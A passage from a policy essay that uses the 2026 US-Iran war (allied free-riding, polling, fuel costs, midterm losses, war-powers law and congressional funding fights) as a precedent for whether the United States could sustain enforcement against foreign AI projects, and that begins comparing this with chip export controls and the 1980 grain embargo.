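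China, India and Pakistan stayed out, and each also made its own arrangement with Iran for the safe passage of its tankers. In an AI campaign, the equivalent would be a country that bought services from the developer the United States was trying to stop. Such a country would benefit from the enforcement without contributing to it, and would also weaken it, as backfill weakens export controls.

Washington meanwhile asked other governments for help that was easier to give. On 16 March the State Department told its diplomats to press them to list Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Lebanese group Hezbollah as terrorist organisations, which would bring sanctions. The navy then took on the blockade and the escorts itself. In July the administration asked for ships again. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth urged Britain and France to lead a naval coalition, and officials planned a conference in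 London to decide which warships would hunt for mines and which would protect merchant shipping. *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol* (McLeary and Webber, 2026) reports that European allies refused to join until they saw a lasting ceasefire, and that the officials interviewed did not expect the plan to move soon. One ally, Saudi Arabia, did fight that summer, helping to strike groups allied with Iran while Iran's allies in Yemen were attacking it. Like the Gulf states that paid for the 1991 war, it was close to the danger.

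Trump resented the allies and talked about punishing them, but he went on paying for the war. This suggests that a president who believes in a policy may direct his anger at free riders without changing the policy. Trump's claim to need nobody also had its limits, since four months later his government was asking for minesweepers again.

### Lives, money and fuel

PBS News reported that the war had killed 18 American service members by late July, though the administration has sought to revise the numbers. The deadliest attack, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six soldiers. The Iraq war had killed about eighty times as many Americans in combat by early 2005.

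The war's financial cost is harder to establish. Gulf News' *US voters fire back* (2026), an opinion article, cites a Fox News report that the Pentagon had estimated it at more than $47 billion, about 2 per cent of what the United States spent on the war in Afghanistan. Foreign governments had covered most of the extra cost of the 1991 Gulf War, but there was little chance of repeating that in 2026, when allies would not lend minesweepers.

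Most Americans experienced the war through gasoline prices. The prices in the table come from RealClearPolitics, except for the September gasoline figure, which is from Gulf News.

| | Before or a year earlier | High point | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent crude, per barrel | $71.32 (27 February) | $138.21 (7 April) | $99.13 (30 November) |
| Regular gasoline, per gallon | $3.00 (December 2025) | above $4.40 (mid-September) | $3.50 (2 December) |

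Americans burn roughly 370 million gallons of gasoline a day, so at an extra dollar a gallon, drivers would pay more than the Pentagon's $47 billion in a little over four months. The comparison is rough, because some of the money went to American oil producers. Trump boasted about their earnings during the midterm campaign, but this did not help his candidates. The war was also not the only cause of higher fuel prices. Ukrainian attacks on Russia's energy industry had taken a lot of diesel off the market, and diesel reached a record of nearly $6.40 a gallon in September.

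In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-March, 55 per cent said that rising gasoline prices had hurt their finances, and by May 63 per cent said so, according to The Jerusalem Post. Higher gasoline prices burdened almost everybody, as slower growth from restraining AI would, but slower growth would be harder to notice than prices posted at the roadside.

### Approval by date and wording

The public did not rally round the president. In an Ipsos poll over the first weekend of the Iran war, 43 per cent of Americans disapproved of the strikes and 27 per cent approved (*More Americans disapprove than approve of U.S. strikes against Iran*, 2026). Just after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, only 23 per cent had called it a mistake.

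The table lists the main polls that asked for approval or disapproval. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or did not answer, so that polls with and without a "not sure" option can be compared.

| Date | Pollster | Question about | For | Against | For, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February–1 March | Reuters/Ipsos | US strikes, "not sure" offered | 27% | 43% | 39% |
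| 13–15 March | Ipsos | US strikes, "not sure" not offered | 38% | 58% | 40% |
| 16–22 March | Pew | Trump's handling | 37% | 61% | 38% |
| 20–23 March | Reuters/Ipsos | US strikes | 35% | 61% | 36% |
| Two months into the war | Pew | Trump's handling | 36% | 62% | 37% |
| August | UMass Amherst | US military actions | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| August | UMass Amherst | Trump's handling | 25% | 68% | 27% |
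| 4–12 November | Reagan Institute | US military actions this year | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| 6–9 November | Reuters/Ipsos | Trump's handling | 26% | 62% | 30% |
| 20–23 November | Economist/YouGov | Decision to go to war | 25% | 57% | 30% |

The March figures come from Ipsos, from Pew Research Center's *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) and from Good Morning America's *Most Americans oppose military action in Iran* (2026). The later figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), the UMass Amherst poll and RealClearPolitics.

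Among people who chose a side, support barely moved in the war's first two weeks. Approval seems to rise by eleven points because the pollsters removed the "not sure" answer for the poll in Ipsos' *U.S. military action in Iran remains unpopular* (2026), and the undecided then split in much the same proportions as everyone else.

After that, support declined slowly. Pew found almost no change between March and late April, although oil prices peaked between its two polls. The clearest falls came after the July fighting. In AP-NORC polls, approval of Trump's handling of Iran fell from 34 per cent in June to 28 per cent in July, and among Republicans from 71 to about 61 per cent (Gulf News, *US poll finds little support for Iran war*, 2026). By 24 August, approval of the war in Reuters/Ipsos polls was at its lowest since the first days (The Korea Times, *Trump approval at record low as support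 for Iran war falls*, 2026). In the Reagan Institute's surveys, approval fell from 54 per cent in June to 45 per cent in November, and strong approval from 31 to 21. Rising costs reduced support, but by less than the shortfall that existed on the first day, before Americans had paid anything.

The parties were also divided from the start. In a second Reuters/Ipsos poll in March, Ipsos (2026) found that 66 per cent of Republicans approved of the strikes, compared with 23 per cent of independents and 5 per cent of Democrats. Republican support sustained the policy, and it also had the most room to fall.

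Support for the strikes in the war's first month ran from 27 to 38 per cent. That is far below the 72 per cent who in 2025 favoured using troops to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and closer to the crude estimate of 32 to 53 per cent for a named target. In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026), a poll from late March, 65 per cent still called it extremely or very important to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. But 67 per cent said the same about preventing a rise in oil and gas prices, and only 27 per cent had much trust in Trump's decisions about using force abroad.

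Trust in the president and doubts about the war's purpose seem to have mattered more to public support than casualties or expectations of success. In May, 66 per cent of people polled, including a third of Republicans, said that Trump had not clearly explained the goals. Mueller's count of casualties explains little, because most opponents had made up their minds before many Americans had died. *Success Matters* predicts that people who expect to win will tolerate losses, but support for this war was low even when most people expected success, and it fell little as that expectation faded. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 8–11 May, listed by the Jewish Virtual Library, 55 per cent thought the United States was very or somewhat likely to achieve its goals in Iran, yet other polls that spring put approval only slightly above a third. By August just 25 per cent agreed that the United States was winning,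 and support had fallen by only a few more points.

### Why one survey found more support

The Reagan Institute's 45 per cent is well above every other result from that month, and RealClearPolitics points to two differences in wording. The Reagan survey asked about "military actions" rather than "war", and it did not mention Trump. Reuters/Ipsos asked about how Trump was handling Iran, and Economist/YouGov asked about the decision to go to war.

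Both differences probably matter, but they do not explain the whole gap. The UMass Amherst poll had one question about the military actions and another about Trump's handling of them. Mentioning Trump raised the negative answers by 14 points and left the positive ones almost unchanged, so leaving out his name mostly moves people from opposed to undecided. Even without his name, support in the UMass poll was 33 per cent among people who took a side, well below the Reagan survey's 47. The rest of the gap may come from the setting, since the Reagan survey is about national defence and people may favour force more after thinking about foreign threats. The phrase "this year" may also have led respondents to count the escorts for tankers. Both explanations are guesses. The nine-point fall since June is a safer finding than the level, because the survey included the question both times.

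The same survey found 55 per cent in favour of "expanding air and naval combat operations against Iran, without committing U.S. ground troops", and 40 per cent against. People who disapproved of the military action so far made up half the sample, and 34 per cent of them backed expanding it, which accounts for about 17 of the 55 points. Some of them may have disapproved because the war was dragging on and thought more bombing would end it. The question also ruled out ground troops, which worried people most, and offered no other policy to choose from.

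The July AP-NORC poll offered several options and found no majority for any of them. Only about two in ten wanted to continue military action, about three in ten wanted to pause and negotiate a ceasefire, two in ten wanted to stop completely, and most of the rest did not know enough to say. In the Reagan survey, 55 per cent favoured expanding the war, but 58 per cent called it extremely or very important to end the conflict as quickly as possible, even if the United States did not fully achieve its goals. At least 13 per cent must have held both of these incompatible views. A president and his critics could therefore both claim majority support from the same survey.

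Support fell from 55 to 45 per cent when pollsters asked about sending a limited number of troops into Iran for missions against nuclear facilities, and to 34 per cent when they asked about a large ground force. A raid to search an AI laboratory would resemble the limited missions, so Americans might divide fairly evenly over it, at least until the first casualties.

### The midterms

On 3 November Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. The next day ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) showed them with 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two races undecided. They won in states as Republican as Texas, Kansas and South Carolina.

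"The reason we lost is the war," Vice President JD Vance wrote the morning after the midterms, according to *Vance says the Iran war cost Republicans the midterms* (Scribner, 2026). Trump had acknowledged on election night that the war played a part. Asked about Vance's post, he called it "largely true" and said he would attack Iran again, according to The Pulse of NH's *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat*. Vance was not neutral, since he had long argued against military interventions and, while considering a run for president in 2028, had an obvious interest in separating himself from an unpopular war.

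The best evidence on what voters thought is the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters that the Associated Press describes in Boston 25 News' *Vance tries to distance himself from Iran war after GOP's deep losses*. About six in ten said that taking military action against Iran was the wrong decision, but fewer voters cited the war than the cost of living as an important factor in their vote for Congress. Only about a third called the war "crucial", while roughly half said that of the cost of living and of corruption in government. Including people who called each issue a "major" factor raises the war's share to 74 per cent, according to Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms*, and the cost of living's to about nine in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats’ stunning midterm blowout* (2026).

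The war's effect on the vote is hard to separate from the economy's, because the war raised prices. Someone who voted against Republicans over gas prices was voting partly about Iran, whichever issue they chose in a poll. But voters also had complaints about prices that a ceasefire would not have resolved. ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices* (2026) makes this point, and in the voter poll 59 per cent were very concerned about the cost of healthcare. Trump's tariffs were also costing a typical household almost $1,000 a year. CBS News (2026), drawing on its own exit polls, attributed the Republican defeat mainly to the economy.

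Nearly everyone who voted for a Democrat called the war wrong, and about eight in ten Republican voters called it right, so a large part of the opposition came from people who would never have voted Republican. Voters who had backed Trump in 2024 and then switched decided the result. Vance said that pollsters, whom he did not name, had told him many of these voters were angry. The war probably lost Republicans many votes, largely through fuel prices. They would probably have lost seats without it, since a president's party nearly always does in midterm elections.

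The defeat did not end the war, at least in the month that followed. Trump said he would have done nothing differently, and the blockade continued into December. Because he cannot run again, he had less to fear from voters than a first-term president, who might give up sooner on enforcing AI restraint at a similar cost. A successor might too, and by November Trump's vice president was already campaigning against the policy in all but name.

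### How much carries over to AI

The United States kept paying for the war for nine months, with no help from most of its allies and the approval of about a third of Americans. The polls give little sign that this unfairness drove opinion. Americans objected to prices, unclear goals and a president they did not trust. No survey included a question about whether the allies' refusal had changed people's minds, so unfairness could have contributed to the other complaints, but evidently not enough to stop the policy. The war's costs did more political damage, even though they were small compared with those of the Iraq war.

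Four differences make the war an uncertain guide, and they do not all point the same way.

Israel shared the bombing with the United States from the first day. That reduced the American burden, but it may also have reduced American support for the war, since Israel was losing popularity. In the Reagan survey, 50 per cent opposed sending Israel weapons and 44 per cent were in favour, the first time opponents had outnumbered supporters. Vance listed the relationship with Israel among the reasons for the defeat. A strike on an AI project without Israel would lack a capable partner but might win over some voters.

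Iran is also much weaker than China, the most likely target of AI enforcement. It has no nuclear weapons and could not seriously attack the American mainland. It hurt the United States mainly by closing a strait. China could do at least as much economic damage by withholding the rare-earth metals that it processes for most of the world, and it could add cyberattacks and missiles. If 18 deaths and an extra dollar a gallon could do this much harm to a governing party, a fight with China would be far more damaging. Data centres would be among the targets in such a fight. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the United States struck Iran again, according to AVDD.

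However, the Iran war's effect on oil prices makes it a misleadingly discouraging precedent for quieter measures, such as sabotaging an AI training run. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reported that, before the oil price had risen much, 45 per cent of Americans said they would be less likely to support the campaign if fuel prices rose, though some of them already opposed it. Few other costs reach so many people so fast. Sabotaging a training run would not raise prices at the pump, and it would lose politicians little support as long as the victim did not retaliate.

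Finally, Iran's main nuclear sites were known, and international inspectors had visited them for years, whereas an AI project may be hidden among ordinary data centres. Even in Iran's case, most Americans suspected in a June CBS News (2026) poll that the strikes had not permanently stopped the nuclear programme. Al Bayan's *طهران تُلاعب الأمريكيين بورقة «هرمز»* reports that Iran's nuclear chief has since said inspectors cannot demand access to sites under threat of attack while their agency refuses to condemn the strikes. A government whose data centre had been bombed would have the same excuse for keeping inspectors out. American voters would then have to decide whether to keep making sacrifices to restrain AI without knowing whether the danger remained.

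## Can a president pay without Congress, and for how long?

Congress never authorised the war with Iran, and by November 2026 most voters thought it was a mistake, yet Trump was able to continue it. American law makes it fairly easy for a president to start using force on his own authority and hard for anyone else to make him stop. The same law would apply to a president who wanted to sabotage or bomb a foreign AI project, so it affects how long the United States could keep up a policy that the public had turned against.

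### From the Constitution to the 60-day limit

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and decide what the government spends, and it makes the president commander in chief. The boundary between their powers is unsettled. Anderson (2026) explains in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that federal courts have often declined to rule on the question, so military operations usually follow the executive branch's view of the law.

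Congress tried to limit presidents in 1973, late in the Vietnam War, by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress declares war, passes a specific authorisation or extends the period. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the extra time to withdraw safely.

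According to Lawfare, the resolution also recognises only three grounds for sending forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. Presidents have generally treated that list as advice and often acted outside it.

The 60-day limit in the 1973 law was meant to force the president to end a war if Congress did nothing. The law also let Congress order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses but does not go to the president for signature or veto.

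Ten years later the Supreme Court undermined this power in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had agreed to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives voted to overrule them, as a statute then allowed either house to do on its own. The Court ruled for Chadha, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but doesn't go to the president. The Court did not rule on the War Powers Resolution itself, so Congress can still claim that the president must obey such a resolution, but administrations of both parties have argued that this part of the law is unconstitutional.

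Congress responded by creating a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which go to the president and have the force of law. Anderson notes that, for political reasons, the fast procedure applies only in the Senate, so the majority's leaders in the House can usually keep such a measure from a vote. A president who wants to go on fighting will also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2020 both houses passed a joint resolution against hostilities with Iran. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate vote to override was 49 to 44, well short of two-thirds. A president can therefore continue an unauthorised war with the support of 34 senators, even if all 100 vote.

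### How administrations have read the limits

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice binds the executive branch, uses a two-part test for military force that Congress has not authorised. The president must be able to conclude that the operation serves important national interests, and the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. Administrations of both parties have used the test, according to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*, an account of a panel of legal experts. In the office's view, an operation usually becomes a war only when it involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements" (quoted in Just Security, a law journal at New York University).

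Trump's lawyers applied the test generously to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, in a 22-page opinion dated 23 December 2025. Anderson describes how they cited the 20,000 troops sent to Haiti and Bosnia in the 1990s as a deployment that was not a war. They compared the danger of escalation with American casualties in Vietnam and Iraq, and concluded that even the death of every member of the team sent to seize Maduro would not by itself have made the raid a war. In earlier opinions, government lawyers had weighed several factors, but now they mainly considered how many Americans might die. Under such a test, an air campaign against a weak country will almost never count as a war, however many foreigners it kills.

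Critics found the reasoning thin. Just Security pointed out that the lawyers concluded only that the president "likely could conclude" that the Venezuelan operation fell short of war, not that it did. A president who wanted more freedom to act could also use older opinions. *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, in the presidential-power newsletter Executive Functions, cites an opinion on Iraq, still in force, in which the office told the president that he could act alone if he judged that military action would protect the national interest.

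The 60-day limit has weakened in a similar way. When it expired during the Libyan air campaign of 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as "hostilities", because American forces were playing a limited supporting role, had no troops on the ground and faced little risk of casualties. That June the House refused to authorise the campaign, by 295 votes to 123, but on the same day it also refused to cut off most of the campaign's funding, by 238 to 180.

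In 2026 the Trump administration found another way round the limit. It had reported the attack on Iran to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. The administration argued that a ceasefire, by then more than three weeks old, had paused the count, and on 1 May Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated". A group of Democratic senators replied that both sides were still using lethal force, that Trump kept threatening to resume the bombing, and that the clock "does not have a pause button". The US Navy was also blockading Iranian ports, which international lawyers have traditionally regarded as an act of war.

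The administration had weakened its own case a few days earlier. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, had defended the attack under international law as the continuation of an armed conflict that had begun by June 2025 at the latest. The ceasefire of that month had not formally ended the conflict, he wrote, and "If a conflict has not ended, then it must be ongoing", according to Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026). The administration was therefore claiming that a ceasefire had ended hostilities in 2026 while denying that the 2025 ceasefire had ended the conflict. Government lawyers could reply that "armed conflict" in international law differs from "hostilities" in an American statute. Even so, a president who accepted both arguments could strike, pause before the sixtieth day, declare hostilities over,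 and strike again.

In July, Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted on the 7th. If that began a new 60-day period, the period ended in early September, but the blockade was still in place in December. The administration calls most of its operations defensive.

### The votes on Iran

Opponents of the war forced more than a dozen votes in 2026. Most of the tallies in the table come from CBS News, and the House's September tally comes from *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (Frudd, 2026).

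| Date | Chamber | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Senate | 47 | 53 | Failed |
| May | Senate | 50 | 47 | Advanced from committee |
| 16 June | Senate | 47 | 48 | Failed |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Adopted |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | Failed |
| September | House | 220 | 204 | Adopted |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Failed |

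The Senate's vote in May came after seven failures. CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reports that four Republicans sided with the Democrats and three others were absent. If those three had voted no, the motion would have failed on a tie. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held the measure back while he looked for more Republican votes. The measure was a joint resolution sponsored by Tim Kaine of Virginia, so it would have bound the president if it had become law.

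In early June the House adopted a concurrent resolution telling Trump to end the war, the first success for the war's opponents there. On 23 June the Senate narrowly adopted it too, with the votes of Republicans Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Bill Cassidy, making it the first measure against the war to pass both houses. The resolution could not bind Trump, and he ignored it, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. But he berated Republican senators at a private lunch the next day. After the lunch several of them changed sides, and the attempt to advance Kaine's resolution, which might have bound him, failed.

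The ceasefire collapsed in July, and on the 23rd the House adopted another resolution with four Republican votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the Senate rejected a separate measure the same day, with Collins the only Republican to vote for it. If Murkowski and Paul, who did not vote, had both voted in favour, the result would have been another tie.

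In September Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, voted against the war for the first time, but Cassidy voted with his party again. One Democrat was absent, according to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026), a report on a website that campaigns against American wars. Her vote would have made the count 50 to 50, and the resolution would still have failed.

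The Republican defeat in the midterm elections did not help the war's opponents in the outgoing Senate. On 19 November, in the Senate's first vote on the war since the elections, the war powers resolution received one vote fewer than in September. This time Tillis voted no. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes him as saying that a measure that never reaches the president is "just a statement from Congress", and reports that he had already made that statement. He said he was using the funding process to hold the defence secretary accountable.

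Senate support for the war hardly changed in eight months. It stayed between 47 and 50 in every vote in the table, so the results depended on absences and on two or three wavering Republicans. Renewed fighting, an approaching election and a heavy defeat in it changed only a few votes. Nearly all Republicans regularly supported the war, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat who did.

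The Republicans who broke away tended to have little to fear from Trump. Cassidy had just lost his primary to an opponent Trump endorsed, and Tillis had announced his retirement after Trump threatened to back a challenger. This doesn't fully explain their votes, because both men later voted with their party when they still had nothing to lose. Most of the other Republicans voted as their supporters wanted, since most Republican voters still backed the war.

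The votes still put every member's position on record before an election in which the war was a major issue, and Trump's reaction in June suggests that he did not regard them as harmless. Anderson notes that even a resolution without legal force is evidence of the will of Congress, which courts weigh when a president's authority is uncertain. He also cites a precedent from Trump's first term in which symbolic votes had more effect. Repeated votes on American support for the war in Yemen led to some binding limits in defence legislation, and the visible Republican opposition helped push the administration to change other policies. By December 2026 the votes on Iran had not ended the blockade or any other operation.

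### Refusing the money

The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated, and it limits any army appropriation to two years. Congress can therefore end a war by refusing to pay for it. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times reported in *Four senators threaten government shutdown unless Congress cuts off Iran war money* that supporters of cutting off the money in 2026 cited 1973 as a precedent.

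The 1973 case is less encouraging than it sounds, because Congress used its strongest power, cutting off money, only after almost all of the Americans who would die in the war were dead. The last American combat troops had left Vietnam that March, but the bombing of Cambodia continued. In June Congress passed an immediate ban on paying for it, and Nixon vetoed the bill. Congress could not override him, so it put a ban in legislation that the government needed to keep operating. Nixon accepted a cut-off for all of Indochina from 15 August, a compromise that allowed six more weeks of bombing.

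Still, withholding money gives the war's opponents an advantage over passing resolutions, because a president can veto an order to stop but not a refusal to give him more money. A majority in one house can block a new appropriation, as can 41 senators when the bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Anderson therefore thinks the most practical way to bind a president without two-thirds of Congress is to attach a limit to a bill he needs too much to veto.

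The refusal takes effect slowly, though. Congress had already funded the armed forces' wages, fuel and existing missiles, so the Iran war could continue until supplies ran short. By December supplies were low enough that the administration wanted about $70 billion to replace them and meet other needs. Trump had also asked Senate Republicans for a $350 billion defence package under a procedure that needs only a simple majority, but some of them resisted. Paul said paying for the war after the election defeat would be tone deaf.

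The regular budget gave Democrats a chance to limit Trump's spending on the war. None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and the temporary law that kept the government open would expire on 11 December. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to pass another temporary bill. On 12 November four Democratic senators said they would oppose any such bill that left Trump free to spend on the war.

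Democrats were divided about going that far. Rosa DeLauro, who expects to lead the House Appropriations Committee in the new Congress, said that "shutting the government down does not end the war" (Rainey, 2026, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*). She is right, because the armed forces continue essential operations during a shutdown.

Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley then proposed money to replenish weapons stocks in exchange for a ban on using funds for force against Iran until Congress authorised the war. Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that the text counted the blockade as force and made exceptions for defending against attacks, intelligence work, non-combat help to allies and evacuating Americans. Accounts differed on whether the ban would cover only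 money in the temporary bill or other funds too. A narrow ban might let the Pentagon keep fighting on money it already had.

The parties also disagreed on the amount. Duckworth was open to $48 billion, about what the Pentagon estimated the war had cost, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026). Even the war's leading opponents were therefore willing to cover its full cost so far and were trying to limit only future spending.

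Several Republicans were receptive. Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said she was open to reasonable limits on offensive operations, and Josh Hawley of Missouri called the proposal sensible. All but three Republican senators had voted against an order to withdraw weeks earlier, but a limit that came with money for munitions was easier to accept. House Republican leaders were less receptive. Steve Scalise opposed adding any such language to the bill, and Tom Cole, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said he would not support a measure the president opposed, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026).

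On 3 December John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said the deal was about 90 per cent complete and waiting for the White House. He told Jewish Insider that his party could accept it because the administration classified everything it did against Iran as defensive, so a ban on offensive operations would be "a fiction" (*Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope*, 2026). He called defunding the blockade a "nonstarter" and claimed that Democrats had given up on it. Kaine said the same week that Democrats were united behind the full amendment.

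The blockade matters most in this dispute because it was the main pressure that the United States was still putting on Iran. A ban that spared it would at most prevent another round of bombing, and might not prevent even that if the administration could label the bombing defensive. Congress would have shown that it could get a promise from the president in return for money, but he would still decide what the promise meant.

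### What this means for stopping an AI project

A president who wanted to stop a foreign AI project could use several legal routes, and Congress has the least control over the least public one.

Covert action, in which the American government intends to hide its role, requires a written finding by the president. He must state that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can approve the operation first and write the finding within 48 hours. He must inform the intelligence committees of both houses, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders. They can object in private but cannot veto the operation.

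Congress can cut off money for covert action if it knows enough about the action to object. It did so in Angola in 1976 and restricted aid to rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Reagan's officials got around the Nicaraguan restrictions with money from Saudi Arabia and from secret arms sales to Iran, which led to the Iran-Contra scandal. But sabotaging a training run would cost little and might never become public. By most accounts, the secret operation against Iran's nuclear programme that produced Stuxnet began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama, despite the change of party and without a public vote. A similar operation against an AI project could plausibly last for years.

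Military cyber operations follow separate rules. In the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year, Congress affirmed that the military can conduct operations in cyberspace short of hostilities, including clandestine ones. It also classified clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the rules for covert action and so need no presidential finding. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations, normally within 48 hours of conducting them.

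The same act contains a stronger permission to act against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but only in response to an active, systematic and continuing campaign of attacks on Americans in cyberspace. Training a dangerous AI system is not such an attack, so the president's lawyers would probably have to rely on the general authority or connect the AI project to Chinese hacking. The general authority would be harder to rely on if the operation destroyed a data centre's cooling system and killed people, because that looks much more like hostilities. A president could still make the Libyan argument that no American had been in danger.

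Air strikes would require a report to Congress within 48 hours and start the 60-day clock. A single night of bombing would be over long before the deadline, as the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were in June 2025. In a repeated campaign, a president could use the ceasefire argument from the Iran war to treat each strike as a new operation. Rebuilding a data centre takes months, so the strikes would have long gaps between them, and the 60 days might never run out even if the campaign lasted for years.

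The Justice Department's test would be a greater obstacle if the target were in China. A war with China could kill Americans on the scale of Vietnam or Iraq, the wars Trump's lawyers used to measure escalation. Even on their permissive reading, a president should ask Congress before striking a Chinese laboratory, but he probably wouldn't have to before striking one in a small country that couldn't retaliate. Anderson doubts that the test offers much protection, since the executive branch's legal views bind a president only as far as he wants them to.

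Retaliation could also enlarge the president's authority. If China answered sabotage by attacking American forces, he could claim the right to defend them, which even the War Powers Resolution recognises as a ground for entering hostilities. An operation that Congress barely knew about could then become a war, and members would be voting on whether to abandon troops under fire. Opponents would have their best chance to stop the policy before the first retaliation, but most of them would not know about it then.

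A search for hidden copies of a model would be different, because it might need soldiers on the ground for months. The lawyers who justified Maduro's capture still accepted that a president needs Congress's approval before sending substantial ground forces into danger for an extended period, though they left the exact limit unclear.

### What voters want, and what the new Congress could do

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,705 adults completed on 9 November, 71 per cent wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the Iran war, including 93 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans (The Straits Times, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*). Ten days later, 3 of the 53 Republican senators voted for a resolution to end the war.

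The poll does not show that 71 per cent would have wanted Congress to decide whether to start the war. Some people may have ignored the mention of legislation and just said that they wanted peace. Others, as with Afghanistan, could approve of the original decision and still want the war to end. The Reagan Institute's survey that month also showed that some Americans wanted both more force and an early end. A president who stopped a dangerous AI project within a week might hear few complaints about bypassing Congress, but one who was still acting without it after nine months should expect many, including from his own party's voters.

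Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. They could pass a joint resolution to end the war, but Trump could veto it. If all 54 Democratic senators except Fetterman voted to override the veto, joined by Murkowski and Paul, they would have 55 votes, 12 short of the 67 required. Removing a president through impeachment also takes two-thirds of the Senate, and 42 per cent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that even trying would be bad for the country.

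The new majorities will have more power over money. Either house can refuse the administration's request for nearly $70 billion in war funding without Trump's consent, and Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he would not get it. Democrats could also write limits into the annual defence bills, which Trump would have to sign or do without. DeLauro wanted the temporary funding to last until the middle of March, when the new Congress could bargain again, and Duckworth promised to return to the subject then. Congress could also authorise a lawsuit, and Anderson thinks judges would be more willing to rule if the president's actions clearly conflicted with a statute.

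In a campaign against AI projects, Congress could limit expensive measures much sooner than cheap ones. A long bombing campaign would eventually need new munitions and therefore new appropriations. Hacking needs neither, so a hostile Congress might be unable to stop it until it discovered the operation and found a bill to which it could attach a ban. But the next president could end the same operation with an order on his first day.

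This strengthens the case for seeking a statute early, even if the president's lawyers say he doesn't need one. Authorisations tend to last. Congress passed one for Iraq in 2002 and did not repeal it until 2025, long after the war it was meant for had ended. Such a statute would not force a later president to continue, but it would give him money, legal cover and some members of both parties who had voted for the policy. But Congress might refuse, as it seemed about to do over Syria in 2013, and the target would then know that the president was acting alone.

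## Would the country accept lost trade, as chip export controls require?

Chip export controls are the only costly form of AI enforcement that the United States has kept up for years, so they are good evidence of how American politics treats lost sales. But their main aim has been an advantage over China, and officials have hardly mentioned AI safety in defending them. People who accept lost sales to beat China in AI might not accept them to slow the AI race.

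The controls have also lasted much longer than an earlier attempt to withhold an important export from a rival. In 1980 the United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, but it abandoned the policy in under 16 months.

### The grain embargo

President Carter imposed the grain embargo in January 1980 to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. An existing agreement let the Soviets buy up to 8 million tonnes of American grain a year without special approval, and Carter kept to it. He blocked another 17 million tonnes that his Agriculture Department had approved the previous October, according to *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation. The blocked grain was about two-thirds of the planned sales.

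Eight days after announcing the embargo, Washington hosted officials from Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Economic Community and asked them not to replace the missing grain. All except the Argentines agreed. Argentina then became a major supplier to the Soviet Union, according to a study for the Agriculture Department by Abbott, Paarlberg and Patterson, agricultural economists at Purdue University. The Heritage paper, Chrontime's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, adds that despite these promises, the Community expanded its sales within a month and Canada's rose by about half during 1980.

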